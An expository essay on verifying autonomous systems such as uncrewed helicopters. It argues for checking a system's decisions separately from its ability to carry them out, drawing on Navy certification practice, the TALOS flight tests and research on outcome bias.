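# Verifying an autonomous system's decisions separately from its ability to accomplish its mission

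## Autonomous systems and the ordinary way of verifying machines

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions based on what it senses, without a person directing each one. Examples include an uncrewed aircraft that finds its own way around a storm, a rover that finds a path between rocks, a spacecraft that reschedules its observations after a fault, and a car that drives itself through a town. The operators state a goal and the machine works out the steps. Its mission is the result they want from it, within limits of time, safety and resources.

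There is no agreed exact definition of an autonomous system. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineers' society IEEE, reports some consensus on three features: the system makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, people intervene little, and the surroundings are complex and hard to predict. The third feature excludes many sophisticated machines. A robot in an assembly plant may run all day without help, but its makers control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict everything it will do, so Leahy and colleagues class it as automated, not autonomous.

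The loose definition causes practical problems. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It reports that the Pentagon's AI centre once asked procurement programmes to come forward if they involved AI. None did, although the centre itself had counted several hundred.

Before anyone uses an autonomous system, someone has to show that it will do its job. Engineers have a long-established method of showing this for ordinary machines, and most of the difficulty with autonomous ones comes from the cases where that method doesn't work.

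### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that it does what its users need, in the setting where they will use it. Suppose an electric kettle's specification requires it to boil a litre of water within four minutes and then switch itself off. An engineer verifies the kettle by filling it, timing it and watching it switch off. The maker then gives it to intended buyers, many of whom have arthritis, and half of them cannot lift it when it is full. The kettle passes verification because the specification has no weight requirement, but it fails validation.

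NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* separates verification from validation in the same way. Verification checks the product against each "shall" statement in the approved requirements. Validation uses the document that describes how people will operate the product to check whether it serves its purpose in its intended environment.

Other sources use the words differently. *Verification (glossary)*, in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, lists several definitions of verification, one of which includes compliance with a regulation or any other imposed condition. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, notes that the distinction depends on what one counts as the requirements and the specification. He calls every mechanised evaluation verification, and keeps "validation" for people reviewing a design against what they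 had in mind. A realistic trial run that NASA's definitions would place under validation could therefore count as verification in Pecheur's usage. NASA's definitions apply here.

### How engineers check an ordinary machine

Verification begins with requirements, each with a criterion for passing. Engineers design the product to meet them and decide how to check each one. NASA's *Product Verification* describes four methods. Inspection means looking at the product, for example to see whether the safety pin carries a red flag reading "Remove Before Flight". Demonstration means using the product once to show that it can do something, as when a pilot sits in a mock-up cockpit and reaches every control. Analysis means calculation or simulation, which engineers mostly use when there is no hardware to try. Testing, the most expensive method, means running the product under controlled conditions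 and recording detailed data.

Engineers verify single components first, then the assemblies and subsystems built from them, and then the whole system. If they can, they finish with an end-to-end test, in which the vehicle, its controls, communications and data processing run through a complete operational scenario together. Whenever a result differs from what they expected, they stop, write a report, and find out whether the product or the test procedure was at fault. Validation tests the product with typical users in realistic conditions. Engineers often draw this process as a letter V, with requirements and design running down the left arm and the matching levels of testing running up the right.

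Engineers keep the amount of testing manageable in two ways. They verify a design once, however many copies they build, and give each copy only a smaller acceptance test for manufacturing faults. They also test a design at the extremes of its environment, such as the hottest and coldest temperatures, and infer that it will work in between. That inference is usually sound for a bracket or a battery, since physical properties tend to change smoothly.

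Software testers follow the same plan using a test harness, which feeds the program a series of inputs and compares each output with the expected one. Each run covers one scenario. Pecheur notes that even for simple systems, covering many situations with few test cases takes skill and money, and that testing a complex system often takes more resources than developing it.

The practice works best on spacecraft that follow scripts. Such a spacecraft carries low-level procedures, each of which operates a piece of hardware, such as a heater, a camera or a wheel motor. Controllers on the ground send it a sequence, which is a time-ordered list of commands that each call one procedure. Engineers test every command by itself, then run the exact sequence on the ground before transmitting it, to catch problems that arise only when one command follows another. The method works because a sequence has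 one path through it, or at most a few, and the engineers know the path before the spacecraft takes it. Early Mars rovers worked this way. Controllers sent an instruction such as "roll ten metres north-east", and the rover carried it out blindly.

The method is still useful even when software has written the script. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, a generative AI model chose the waypoints for two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres. Engineers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, tested the resulting commands on a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars. Although an AI had planned the route, the engineers were checking a fixed list of commands.

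### From sensing to acting

A machine that chooses its actions as it goes has no such list. It runs in a loop. Sensors take in raw signals, and perception software turns them into objects and conditions, such as a pedestrian ahead or a battery at 40 per cent. The machine stores these in a world model, its internal record of its surroundings and its own condition. It uses that record to work out what may happen next and what it could do, then selects one course of action. The final stage is execution, which covers everything involved in carrying out the decision, from the software that drives the motors to the grip of the tyres. The world changes, the sensors pick up the change, and the loop starts again. The part that selects the course of action is called the decision logic. It may be a set of rules written by programmers, a planner that computes each choice afresh, or a model trained on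 data.

A better-known version of the loop comes from air combat. In the 1970s John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, described fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. A pilot sees the opponent turn, interprets the turn using what he knows, picks a response, flies it, and looks again. According to HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), the loop is one of the most widely cited ideas in modern military thought, and a much debated one.

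In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) apply the loop to machines. They write that a machine perceives, reasons and *selects*, and avoid "decides" for the last step because a machine makes decisions at every stage. Where a person at a crossing sees three people, a machine has to determine whether a sensor reading marks the presence of anything, then what kind of thing it is, then how many there are, and somebody had to design or train each of those judgements into it. Sparrow and colleagues also concede that some AI methods have no clean divisions between the stages. Certain simple robots, for example, connect sensor to motor so directly that nobody can point to a separate decision step.

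The loop alone does not make a machine hard to test. Anti-lock brakes follow the same loop. They read an easily understood sensor, compare the reading with a threshold, and pump the brakes or leave them alone. Sparrow and colleagues think such devices pose no new problem for testers, because their decisions depend on so few quantities.

### Why nobody can test every case

Autonomous systems differ from ordinary machines in the number of quantities involved. Pecheur notes that if K processes run in parallel and each can be in any of N states, the whole system can be in as many as N^K states.

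Suppose that an uncrewed aircraft inspects a pipeline, and that only ten things affect its choices, including the wind, the visibility, its battery charge and the strength of its radio link. If each has just five levels, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing one combination a minute without a break would take more than 18 years. Adding two more quantities with five levels each would multiply the number of combinations by 25, to about 244 million, and testing them would take 464 years. Some combinations can never occur, so these figures are upper limits. However, they cover only the conditions at a single moment, and a machine's choice may also depend on what has happened so far. A scripted aircraft has one possible flight, while an aircraft that picks one of four actions at each of twenty points has 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion.

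Ordinary software, like autonomous systems, has far too many states to test one by one, so testers group them. If a thermostat treats every temperature between 10 and 18 degrees alike, one test at 15 covers the whole range. But a tester can group cases only if she knows where the behaviour changes, and with autonomous systems she often does not. Sparrow and colleagues describe the space of possible states as too complex and nonlinear for the usual statistical designs to guarantee that a set of tests covers it. Two situations that look nearly identical to a person may lead to different choices, so testers cannot safely infer from tests at the hottest and coldest temperatures how the system will behave in between. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists a related problem with "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot see: nobody knows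 how they will perform in an untested scenario.

An autonomous controller can pass a test and later fail in the same scenario. Several parts of it usually run at once, and small differences in timing can make it respond differently to the same inputs. Pecheur's example is Remote Agent, the NASA software that in May 1999 became the first AI program to control an operational spacecraft, Deep Space One. Its engineers had tested it extensively for a year, but they had to stop it a few hours after it took over because two threads of the program had deadlocked, meaning that neither could continue. The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when events inside the program happen in a particular order, and that order had never occurred on the ground. The engineers restarted Remote Agent two days later, and it met all its objectives.

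Learned components bring a different problem, which Koopman and Wagner's *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* describes for self-driving cars. The left arm of the V calls for written requirements, but when a car learns to recognise pedestrians from examples, many of its requirements are only implicit in the training data, and the tester has no "shall" statement to check against.

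Sparrow and colleagues reject testing autonomous systems on only a sample of cases, because nobody is likely to know how often each kind of case occurs. A pollster can question a sample of voters instead of all of them, but the method depends on drawing different kinds of people in roughly the proportions found in the population.

Suppose the pipeline aircraft fails whenever low sun over water shines straight into its camera. Its testers draw a thousand flights at random from a simulator in which this happens once in 10,000 flights. The chance that any of these flights includes it is under 10 per cent, so the aircraft will most likely pass every test. Its owner then uses it on a west-facing coast, where the sun shines into the camera on one flight in a hundred, so it fails at that rate. The testers' arithmetic was correct, but their frequencies were wrong for that coast, and they could not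 have discovered this by drawing more flights from the same simulator.

An enemy makes this worse because it would seek out conditions that cause failures, such as a low sun. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) thinks that testers might as well treat the environment as an adversary. Testers also can't simply wait for real-world frequency data. Leahy and colleagues observe that showing from road data that a car has fewer than one accident per million hours would require first letting unverified cars drive for a very long time.

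### Two ways to fail

Ordinary methods can verify a large part of an autonomous machine without special difficulty. In *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, Brat and Jonsson examine a rover whose software has two layers. One contains the controllers for wheels and other devices, and the other plans what the rover will do. The controllers are fairly small programs, much like those in any machine with a computer inside it, and Brat and Jonsson expect existing tools to handle their code. They call verifying the planner "an enormous challenge". Each controller also depends on the hardware behaving in a certain way, and ultimately only field trials, not code analysis, can show whether it does.

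A machine can fail by making the wrong choice or by failing to carry out the right one. Leahy and colleagues use the rule that a car which sees a pedestrian must stop at least ten feet away. One car might mistake the pedestrian for a shadow and keep its speed. Another might recognise the pedestrian and brake in what should be good time, but fail to stop because its brakes are worn. Both cars hit the pedestrian, so a tester who notes only whether the car stopped records the same result twice, even though the first car needs different software and the second needs its brakes repaired. The proposal to check decisions separately from the ability to carry them out is a response to this gap in the record.

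## The case for checking decisions and mission accomplishment separately

The US Navy already judges decisions and machines separately, because a person makes the decisions. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) describes how. Costello, then a serving naval officer, wrote this doctoral dissertation to find out what the Navy could do about an aircraft with no pilot to judge.

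### Clearing the aircraft and qualifying the pilot

Engineers at the Naval Air Systems Command who specialize in fields such as flight controls, software and system safety each review the evidence for their own field, which can range from an expert's opinion to a detailed engineering analysis. When they have all signed, the command issues a flight clearance for the aircraft. The clearance certifies that the aircraft can safely complete its mission when a qualified pilot flies it, but does not cover what happens if the pilot makes bad decisions.

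A squadron's commanding officer is responsible for qualifying its pilots. To become a helicopter aircraft commander, the Navy's term for a fully qualified helicopter pilot, a candidate needs at least 500 flight hours, including 150 in helicopters, and must complete a syllabus of training flights. A board of officers then questions the candidate for about two hours. Costello sat in on three of these boards. A junior member asked for facts, such as the limits on oil pressure, while the others described situations in which something had gone wrong and asked what the candidate would do. One commanding officer likes to ask about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery, a question with no right answer. The board makes a recommendation, but the commanding officer makes the final decision, which depends on whether he or she trusts the candidate's judgement when things don't go as planned.

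The Navy's division between deciding and doing is approximate, because the commanding officer also judges a candidate's skill at the controls, for example in landing a helicopter without engine power. In an aircraft without a pilot, flight-control software takes over that skill, and engineers know how to check it, but there is no replacement for the commanding officer's assessment of judgement. Costello wrote in 2020 that no approved process existed for certifying an aircraft to make a pilot's decisions. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) still described an initial strategy, which people from government, industry and universities had worked out at a two-day online summit in June 2021.

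Applying the Navy's division to an autonomous machine gives two checks. A decision check verifies that the system makes the correct decision in the situation it faces. A mission check uses ordinary verification and validation to find out whether the system can still accomplish its mission given that decision. "The split" means doing these checks separately and then combining the results.

### Certifying one decision

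Costello and Huan Xu, his supervisor at the University of Maryland, worked on the missing half, verifying the system's decisions. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (Costello and Xu, 2020) examines a single task, landing a large helicopter on unprepared ground, such as a field beside a highway or a gap between buildings. They chose this task because it requires judgement, whereas most earlier work on certifying autonomy had dealt with clear-cut rules, such as keeping a set distance from other aircraft.

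Navy pilots choose a landing site with a checklist called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Costello and Xu interviewed the officers who qualify pilots, followed junior pilots through their training, and turned the checklist into eight yes-or-no assessments. In Costello's version for the H-60 helicopter, the site needs an unobstructed circle 75 feet across. The ground may slope by up to five degrees fore and aft and two degrees from side to side, and it must lie below 3,000 feet. The headwind must be between 2 and 20 knots, with less than 5 knots of crosswind. The helicopter also needs a power margin of 10 per cent and safe routes in and out. The eight answers have 256 possible combinations, and only one permits a landing. If an answer changes to "no" during the approach, the helicopter flies its escape route and starts again.

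Together the assessments define what Costello calls a clearance envelope. The software may choose any option within the envelope, but must revert to fixed behaviour at its edge. For instance, on an empty football field in calm air, every spot between the two 15-yard lines passes, and nobody has to predict which one the helicopter will pick. Officials approve the software on the basis that it will not land anywhere that fails an assessment. This makes the decision check much smaller, since testers only have to show that every choice falls within an acceptable set.

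To examine the rules, Costello and Xu wrote them in PVS, a program that checks logical proofs. Costello then applied them to 11 made-up landing sites, ten of which each broke one condition, and only the site that broke none passed. He says this does not formally verify any software. The logic mostly joins conditions with "and", and the hard part, such as whether the slope really is two degrees, is assumed. Four naval commanders with the authority to qualify pilots agreed that the assessments would be enough to qualify software for this task if the assumptions held.

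The flight tests used different software, TALOS, which Aurora Flight Sciences had built to demonstrate automatic resupply of Marines. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (Costello, Jewell and Xu, 2020) analyses flights by a UH-1 helicopter running TALOS. The software covered only part of the SWEEP list, and a safety pilot was always on board. The researchers treated the flights as if they were part of the Navy's two stages of flight testing. In developmental testing, test pilots check a system against the requirements in its contract. In operational testing, pilots with regular squadron experience fly the system in realistic conditions to show whether it suits its mission.

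Costello counts six flights over prepared sites at Quantico, Virginia, as the developmental stage. TALOS made 33 landings there without violating any of the contract's landing requirements. When the testers drove a golf cart into the landing zone, the helicopter broke off its approach and left by its escape route. Costello would have passed TALOS at this stage. The operational stage was 15 flights at Twentynine Palms, a desert base in California, where Marines on exercise chose the sites. TALOS made 46 more landings, one of them in a dust cloud that the safety pilot considered a full brownout, in which the crew cannot see the ground. But it also rejected sites that the safety pilot thought usable. Its rules treated an object 11 inches high as an obstacle, and in the desert many such objects were shrubs and tumbleweed that the rotor's wind would have blown aside. At one dirt runway, the Marines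 had marked the landing spot with sandbags, but TALOS classified them as an obstruction and picked another spot.

Costello showed the results to senior officers who qualify pilots, and they all agreed that TALOS was not fit to make a pilot's decisions. He concluded that the Navy would not clear it.

The desert flights provided some unplanned evidence for checking decisions and mission accomplishment separately. More than once, the safety pilot took the controls and landed the same helicopter at a site that TALOS had rejected. The helicopter could evidently land there, so the fault lay in TALOS's decision. If the pilot had not tried, a record of the failed delivery would not have shown whether the site was too difficult for the aircraft.

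The officers also complained that TALOS stopped searching as soon as it found a site that met its rules, whereas they expect a pilot to pick the best site available. A choice can therefore stay inside the clearance envelope and still be worse than the one a qualified pilot would make.

Costello's last experiment simulated how inaccurate an aircraft's sensors can get before its decisions become unsound. An unarmed surveillance aircraft has to withdraw when a hostile aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles, and flee for good at 10. It locates the other aircraft with a radar and an infrared sensor, each of which measures direction, elevation angle and distance. Costello gave each of these six measurements three levels of error, ran all 729 combinations, and fitted a formula that predicts how far the aircraft's estimate will be from the hostile aircraft's true position. Four senior officers judged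 that the aircraft could make the decision soundly if its estimate was off by less than 800 metres at 20 nautical miles and less than 400 metres at 10.

In 25 further runs, the formula missed the simulated gap by an average of 6 per cent at 20 miles and 9 per cent at 10. Single predictions missed by as much as 30 per cent, but all the misses above 10 per cent were overestimates, which err towards caution. The rule for withdrawing was the same in every run, and only the quality of the information changed. In the University of Maryland's *Completing a Doctorate*, a news story about the research, Costello describes the problem as "garbage in, garbage out". A decision check therefore has to specify how good the machine's information must be. The limits here still come from the opinion of four officers, but engineers can test a sensor against them because they are numerical.

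Costello's method is a single sequence of eight steps, from writing requirements through analysis and simulation to flight tests and a report. The flight tests examine decisions and flying together, and Costello and Xu do not present their work as a split between a decision check and a mission check. Costello tried different steps on different systems, and no system went through the whole method. The landing rules existed on paper, TALOS flew, and the surveillance aircraft was a simulation. The case for the split takes from his work the Navy's existing division of labour and an attempt to cover the half left undone when there is no pilot.

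### Redfield's three questions

In *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, Signe Redfield, who works on robotics at the US Naval Research Laboratory, comes closer to separating decisions from mission accomplishment. Redfield sums up verification in three questions and illustrates each with a robot and a cup. "Can it do the right thing?" is about whether the robot can pick up a cup. "Does it do the right thing?" is about which cup it picks up. "What is the right thing, anyway?" is about whether it should be picking up a cup at all.

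The third question helps explain what happened in the desert flights. The helicopter could land among the shrubs, and TALOS followed its rule about obstacles, but the people who wrote the rule had not understood what the helicopter would need to do in a desert.

Redfield checks physical capability first, because a robot that cannot pick up a cup needs no further evaluation. She checks the decision logic next, and good components don't help if that logic is wrong. The split defined above uses the opposite order, checking the decision first and then the machine's ability to carry it out. Redfield also evaluates the whole system at her second stage, so she does not isolate the decision logic as completely as the split requires.

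If a team stops when a design fails its first check, it saves the cost of the second, so the order of the checks affects the average cost. Suppose a capability check costs $20,000 and one design in ten fails it, while a decision check costs $200,000 and three designs in ten fail it, with the failures independent. Starting with capability costs 20,000 + 0.9 × 200,000, or $200,000, on average. Starting with decisions costs 200,000 + 0.7 × 20,000, or $214,000. In general, it is cheaper to start with the check that has the lower ratio of cost to chance of failure, which will often be the capability check if it is a simple physical test.

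But a decision check can also make the mission check smaller. An aircraft may be capable of 50 manoeuvres but have decision logic that only ever orders ten of them. At $20,000 per manoeuvre, testing all 50 costs $1 million, while testing only those ten costs $200,000. Redfield's order avoids studying the decisions of a machine that could never do the job, while checking decisions first avoids testing actions the machine will never take. A team could get most of both savings by doing a quick capability check, then checking the decisions, and then doing the full mission check.

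### Five premises

Neither Costello and Xu nor Redfield gives an argument for checking decisions and mission accomplishment separately. The following list is a reconstruction of what must be true for two separate checks to replace a single check, with the landing helicopter as the example.

1. Testers can identify a decision apart from its execution. TALOS, for instance, showed the safety pilot its escape route before each approach, so he could see part of its plan before the helicopter carried it out. Some machines, such as the simple robots that connect sensor to motor directly, have no such moment.

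2. Testers can judge whether a decision is correct without knowing how it turned out. A clear, level site is still a good choice if a gearbox fails on the way down. This requires a standard of correctness that people can agree on beforehand, and Costello had to get his from the opinions of officers.

3. The possible decisions are few enough for engineers to check each one as an ordinary engineering task. Costello's landing rules lead to only a handful of actions, such as approaching, landing, breaking off and going back for fuel, although each action can take place at any number of sites.

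4. Whether a decision is correct does not depend on how the machine carries it out, and the machine's ability to carry it out does not depend on how it reached the decision. A helicopter should descend equally well whether a planner or a person chose the site. The SWEEP list already strains this premise, because the power available helps to determine whether a site is a good choice.

5. The two results combine into a claim about the whole system. If the helicopter chooses correctly, and can do whatever it correctly chooses, then it will accomplish its mission. With probabilities in place of certainties, the combination is harder, because the two checks may not have covered the same conditions.

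Separate checking depends on each premise for a different reason. If testers cannot find a decision, or have no standard for judging it, they cannot check it. If there are too many decisions, the mission check never ends. If deciding and acting affect each other, the combined system may fail even though both checks pass. And if the results do not combine, the developer cannot tell a buyer whether the machine works, even with a certificate from each check.

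### What the split could save

The largest potential benefit of checking decisions and actions separately is a reduction in the number of tests. Suppose the landing software can encounter 10,000 situations and must choose one of four actions in each. Suppose too that 200 physical conditions, each a combination of load, temperature and wear, affect how well the helicopter flies. Testing every situation under every condition would take 10,000 × 200, or 2 million, runs. Checking them separately would take 10,000 runs for the choices and 4 × 200, or 800, for the actions, a total of 10,800. Most of the 10,000 can be simulations, which are much cheaper than flights.

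The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If a heavy load should affect the choice of site as well as the descent, the situations must include load too, and the 10,000 grows. The reduction is still large as long as most physical conditions are irrelevant to the choice.

Checking decisions and mission accomplishment separately also lets engineers reuse evidence. Costello notes that every software update to the Navy's F/A-18 family of jets requires rigorous regression testing. Testers repeat earlier tests in simulations, then in laboratories with real hardware, then in flight, to make sure the update has broken nothing. Redfield lists as an open problem how to prove that a patch has introduced no new kinds of failure without redoing the entire verification. Separate checks partly solve this problem. If new decision software orders the same actions as the old, within the same limits, the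 evidence that the aircraft can perform those actions is still valid, and engineers need to repeat only the decision check. New rotor blades would require a new mission check, but not a new decision check unless they changed the limits that the software relies on.

Existing aircraft would benefit in the same way. The Navy has cleared the MQ-8 Fire Scout, a large uncrewed helicopter, on the understanding that a human operator is responsible for operating it safely. If software took over the operator's decisions, much of the engineering evidence about the helicopter would still be valid, and the new work could focus on the software.

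Finally, separate checks make it clearer who is responsible. The pilot is currently responsible when something unexpected happens, and Costello asks who would be responsible in an aircraft without one. With separate checks, whoever signs the decision check would be responsible for a bad choice, and whoever signs the mission check would be responsible if the machine could not carry out a good one. The Navy's specialists are used to this, since each already signs for one field. They would need to settle in advance who signs for the sensors, because both checks rely on them.

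### Four possible outcomes

A flight can go four ways, depending on whether the decision was right and whether the aircraft accomplished its mission. In the table, the two TALOS examples come from Costello's account of the desert flights, and the other two are hypothetical.

| | Mission accomplished | Mission not accomplished |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | TALOS picks a clear site and lands the helicopter in a full brownout. | An uncrewed helicopter picks a clear site, but a worn engine gives too little power to hover, and it turns back with its cargo. |
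| Wrong decision | An uncrewed helicopter picks an approach path with a cable across it, happens to pass above the cable, and delivers its cargo. | TALOS rejects a usable site where Marines are waiting for water, and the safety pilot has to land by hand. |

Testers who look only at results will miss a wrong decision that ends well, because they have no failure to investigate. TALOS nearly produced such a case at Quantico. On two of the six flights that Costello counts as the developmental stage, it flew the helicopter toward trees after take-off, and the safety pilot had to take over. The second time, in January 2018, he steered past the trees and handed control back, and the helicopter flew itself for more than half an hour and completed its delivery. A list of completed deliveries would include that flight, as would Costello's tally of successful developmental flights, because he assessed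 only the landings.

Aurora's engineers traced the fault to a delay. The laser scanner detected the trees quickly, but the software took several seconds to add them to its height map and plan a route around them, and by then the helicopter was already moving. The engineers made the helicopter wait longer before setting off, and the problem did not come back.

A right decision that ends badly can mislead testers in the opposite direction. If they saw only that the helicopter with the worn engine had turned back, they might rewrite the software to avoid sites like the one it had chosen. The helicopter would then reject good sites, and its engine would still be worn.

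The table sorts flights after they happen, but the two checks are meant to work beforehand. A sound decision check should rule out both outcomes in the bottom row, and a sound mission check should rule out the worn-engine case.

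## What makes a decision correct

The officers who found TALOS unfit compared its choices with a pilot's. A tester who compared those choices only with TALOS's own rules would have called its rejection of usable desert sites correct. Testers therefore need to define "correct" before checking decisions, and premise 2 requires a definition they can apply without knowing how a decision turned out.

### Six standards

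There are at least six candidates:

1. Rules: a decision is correct if it breaks none of the rules that people have laid down for the system.
2. Beliefs: a decision is correct if no other available action would serve the system's goals better, assuming that its world model is accurate.
3. Evidence: a decision is correct if no other action would serve the goals better in light of all the data that had reached the system, whether or not its software made proper use of them.
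4. Facts: a decision is correct if no other action would serve the goals better given the true state of the world at that moment, including facts that no sensor had picked up.
5. Qualified human: a decision is correct if a person qualified for the job, with the same information, would have made it.
6. Success: a decision is correct if the system went on to accomplish its mission.

A machine's "beliefs" are the contents of its world model, and the word doesn't imply that the machine has a mind. Beliefs can differ from the evidence when the software processes its data incorrectly, and the evidence can differ from the facts when a sensor is broken or missing. Mission success also depends on what happens after the decision.

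### A false fuel reading

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is carrying blood to a clinic. It took off with 50 litres of fuel, has burned 20, and needs 12 of the remaining 30 to finish the trip. A fault then makes the fuel gauge drop from 30 litres to 8 within a second. A separate flow meter in the fuel line has correctly recorded 20 litres burned, but the software takes the fuel level only from the gauge, so it enters 8 litres in the world model. A rule requires the aircraft to divert to the nearest airfield whenever the gauge shows less fuel than the rest of the trip needs. The aircraft diverts and lands safely. An ambulance crew that happens to be at the airfield drives the blood to the clinic in time.

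| Standard | Was it correct to divert? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Yes | The gauge showed less than 12 litres. |
| Beliefs | Yes | With 8 litres, the aircraft would have run dry before the clinic. |
| Evidence | No | The flow meter and the sudden drop both pointed to a broken gauge. |
| Facts | No | The tank held 30 litres. |
| Qualified human | Disputed | One pilot might trust the flow meter and fly on, while another might land to be safe. |
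| Success | Yes | The blood arrived in time. |

If the ambulance crew had left ten minutes earlier, the last answer would have been "no" instead of "yes", even though the aircraft would have done the same thing for the same reasons.

Whether diverting is correct on the evidence depends on the probability and cost of each outcome. No leak could drain 22 litres in a second, so suppose the data leave only a 0.1 per cent chance that the tank is almost empty. A crash would cost $2 million and a failed delivery $50,000. Flying on has an expected cost of 0.001 × 2,000,000, or $2,000, while diverting costs $50,000, since the aircraft could not count on an ambulance. Diverting would be the better choice only if the chance of an empty tank were above 2.5 per cent. If the aircraft had no flow meter and the gauge had fallen slowly, the chance might well be that high, and diverting would then be correct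 on the evidence even though it was still wrong on the facts.

A decision is best judged against the evidence available to the system at the time. Judging it against the system's beliefs would be too lenient, since an aircraft whose world model always showed a full tank could fly until it ran out of fuel without making an incorrect decision. The actual facts are too strict a standard because no designer can build an aircraft that responds to facts its sensors cannot reveal. Testers can still judge decisions against the system's beliefs to examine the decision logic by itself, provided that someone else checks how the system formed those beliefs.

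Premise 2 is compatible with every standard except success. A tester with a complete record of the flight up to the diversion could apply the other five standards before the aircraft landed, although judging the decision against the facts would also require finding out what was really in the tank.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

In decision analysis, which applies probabilities and the values of outcomes to practical choices, success is not a test of a single decision. The distinction between a decision and its outcome is one of the themes of *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, a textbook by Ronald Howard and Abbas. Matheson (2026), in *Engineering Good Decisions*, describes Howard as one of the field's founders.

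People who choose under uncertainty control their choice but not what happens next. Two people can make the same choice with the same information and get different results, and judging by results would mean calling one decision good and the other bad. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who called a decision "a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds. On that view, the aircraft should have flown on to the clinic, even if the tank had turned out to be empty.

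Poker players reason in the same way, according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transport managers. They consider a play with a 51 per cent chance of winning correct even when it loses, and they disparage judging a play by its outcome as "resulting". The guide adds that a player who reasons this way will be better off over many plays, and *Defining Decision Quality* makes the same claim for decisions in general.

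A small advantage can take a large number of hands to show in the results. If each hand wins or loses the same amount, a player with a 51 per cent chance of winning each hand has only about a 54 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 hands, but about a 98 per cent chance after 10,000. An operator with years of deliveries could therefore learn something about its aircraft's decisions from outcomes alone. Costello's 15 operational flights are far too few to reveal a difference of that size.

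A decision-maker is still at fault if it believes whatever is convenient. The National Academies guide lists four marks of a good decision: it fits the facts, it fits the values of whoever makes it, it is practical, and it can change when new information arrives. To meet the first, decision-makers have to examine their beliefs and gather the information needed to make those beliefs accurate. The aircraft did not meet this requirement because it ignored its flow meter.

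### Outcome bias

Even people who accept the argument find it hard to apply. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments in which participants judged other people's decisions. The participants had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, plus the outcome.

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in outcome, students rated the success higher in 44 per cent and the failure higher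 in 9 per cent. The rest were ties, partly because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, though all seven had rated the successes higher. Four students said they had ignored the outcomes, but the ratings of all four showed the bias.

In medical cases, participants might suspect that the physician knew something more, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Forty participants rated his choice from −30 to 30. When he gambled, their average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They judged a good decision to be bad because of its outcome, even though the odds were printed in front of them.

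The fourth experiment comes closest to separating the decision from its execution. Baron and Hershey told 29 participants that the physician who made the decision didn't carry out the procedure and had no control over who did. In a pilot study without that statement, some participants had mentioned surgical skill as a reason for taking the outcome into account. The statement removed that reason, but good outcomes still raised ratings of the decisions by an average of 2.9 points on a 60-point scale, and predictions of the physician's future competence by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. Both averages exclude participants who thought that outcomes should count. These effects are small, but testers often have to turn a judgement into a pass or a fail, and a few points can change the result near the threshold.

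In the last experiment, the outcome affected participants' judgments more than whether the decision was sensible. Participants imagined another student drawing cards on behalf of them both, where a red card won each of them $20. The student drew first from a "mystery" deck with an unknown mix of colours, replaced the card, and then switched to an ordinary deck. A red card from the mystery deck suggests that it holds many reds, so switching was sensible after a loss but not after a win. Yet when both draws won, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

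*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online. This time different people judged the successes and the failures, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The successes again got higher ratings.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence. If investigators don't know what a decision-maker knew, a disaster is a reason to suspect a bad decision, which is why people set up inquiries into space-shuttle accidents. Outcomes can also teach people the odds for the next decision of the same kind. Testers of an autonomous system often have less need than investigators of human decisions to treat a bad outcome as a clue, because testers can record what information reached the system and when. They can also guard against outcome bias by showing reviewers the record only up to the moment of the decision. Costello's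 officers saw the results of the desert flights before they judged TALOS, so outcomes could have influenced them too.

### "If the mission is completed, the system worked"

Some engineers have nevertheless defined a working autonomous system by its success. The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group, which first met at the Naval Research Laboratory in April 2014, agreed on some terms only for its own discussions. It defined autonomy as the freedom to do something that the operator might not have done, and added that "if the mission is completed, the system worked".

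Defining a correct decision by its success makes sense if a machine is free to do what its operator would not have done, because testers then cannot mark it down merely for being different. A planner might find a successful route that no pilot would think of, but testers would count it as an error if they judged it by what a qualified human would do.

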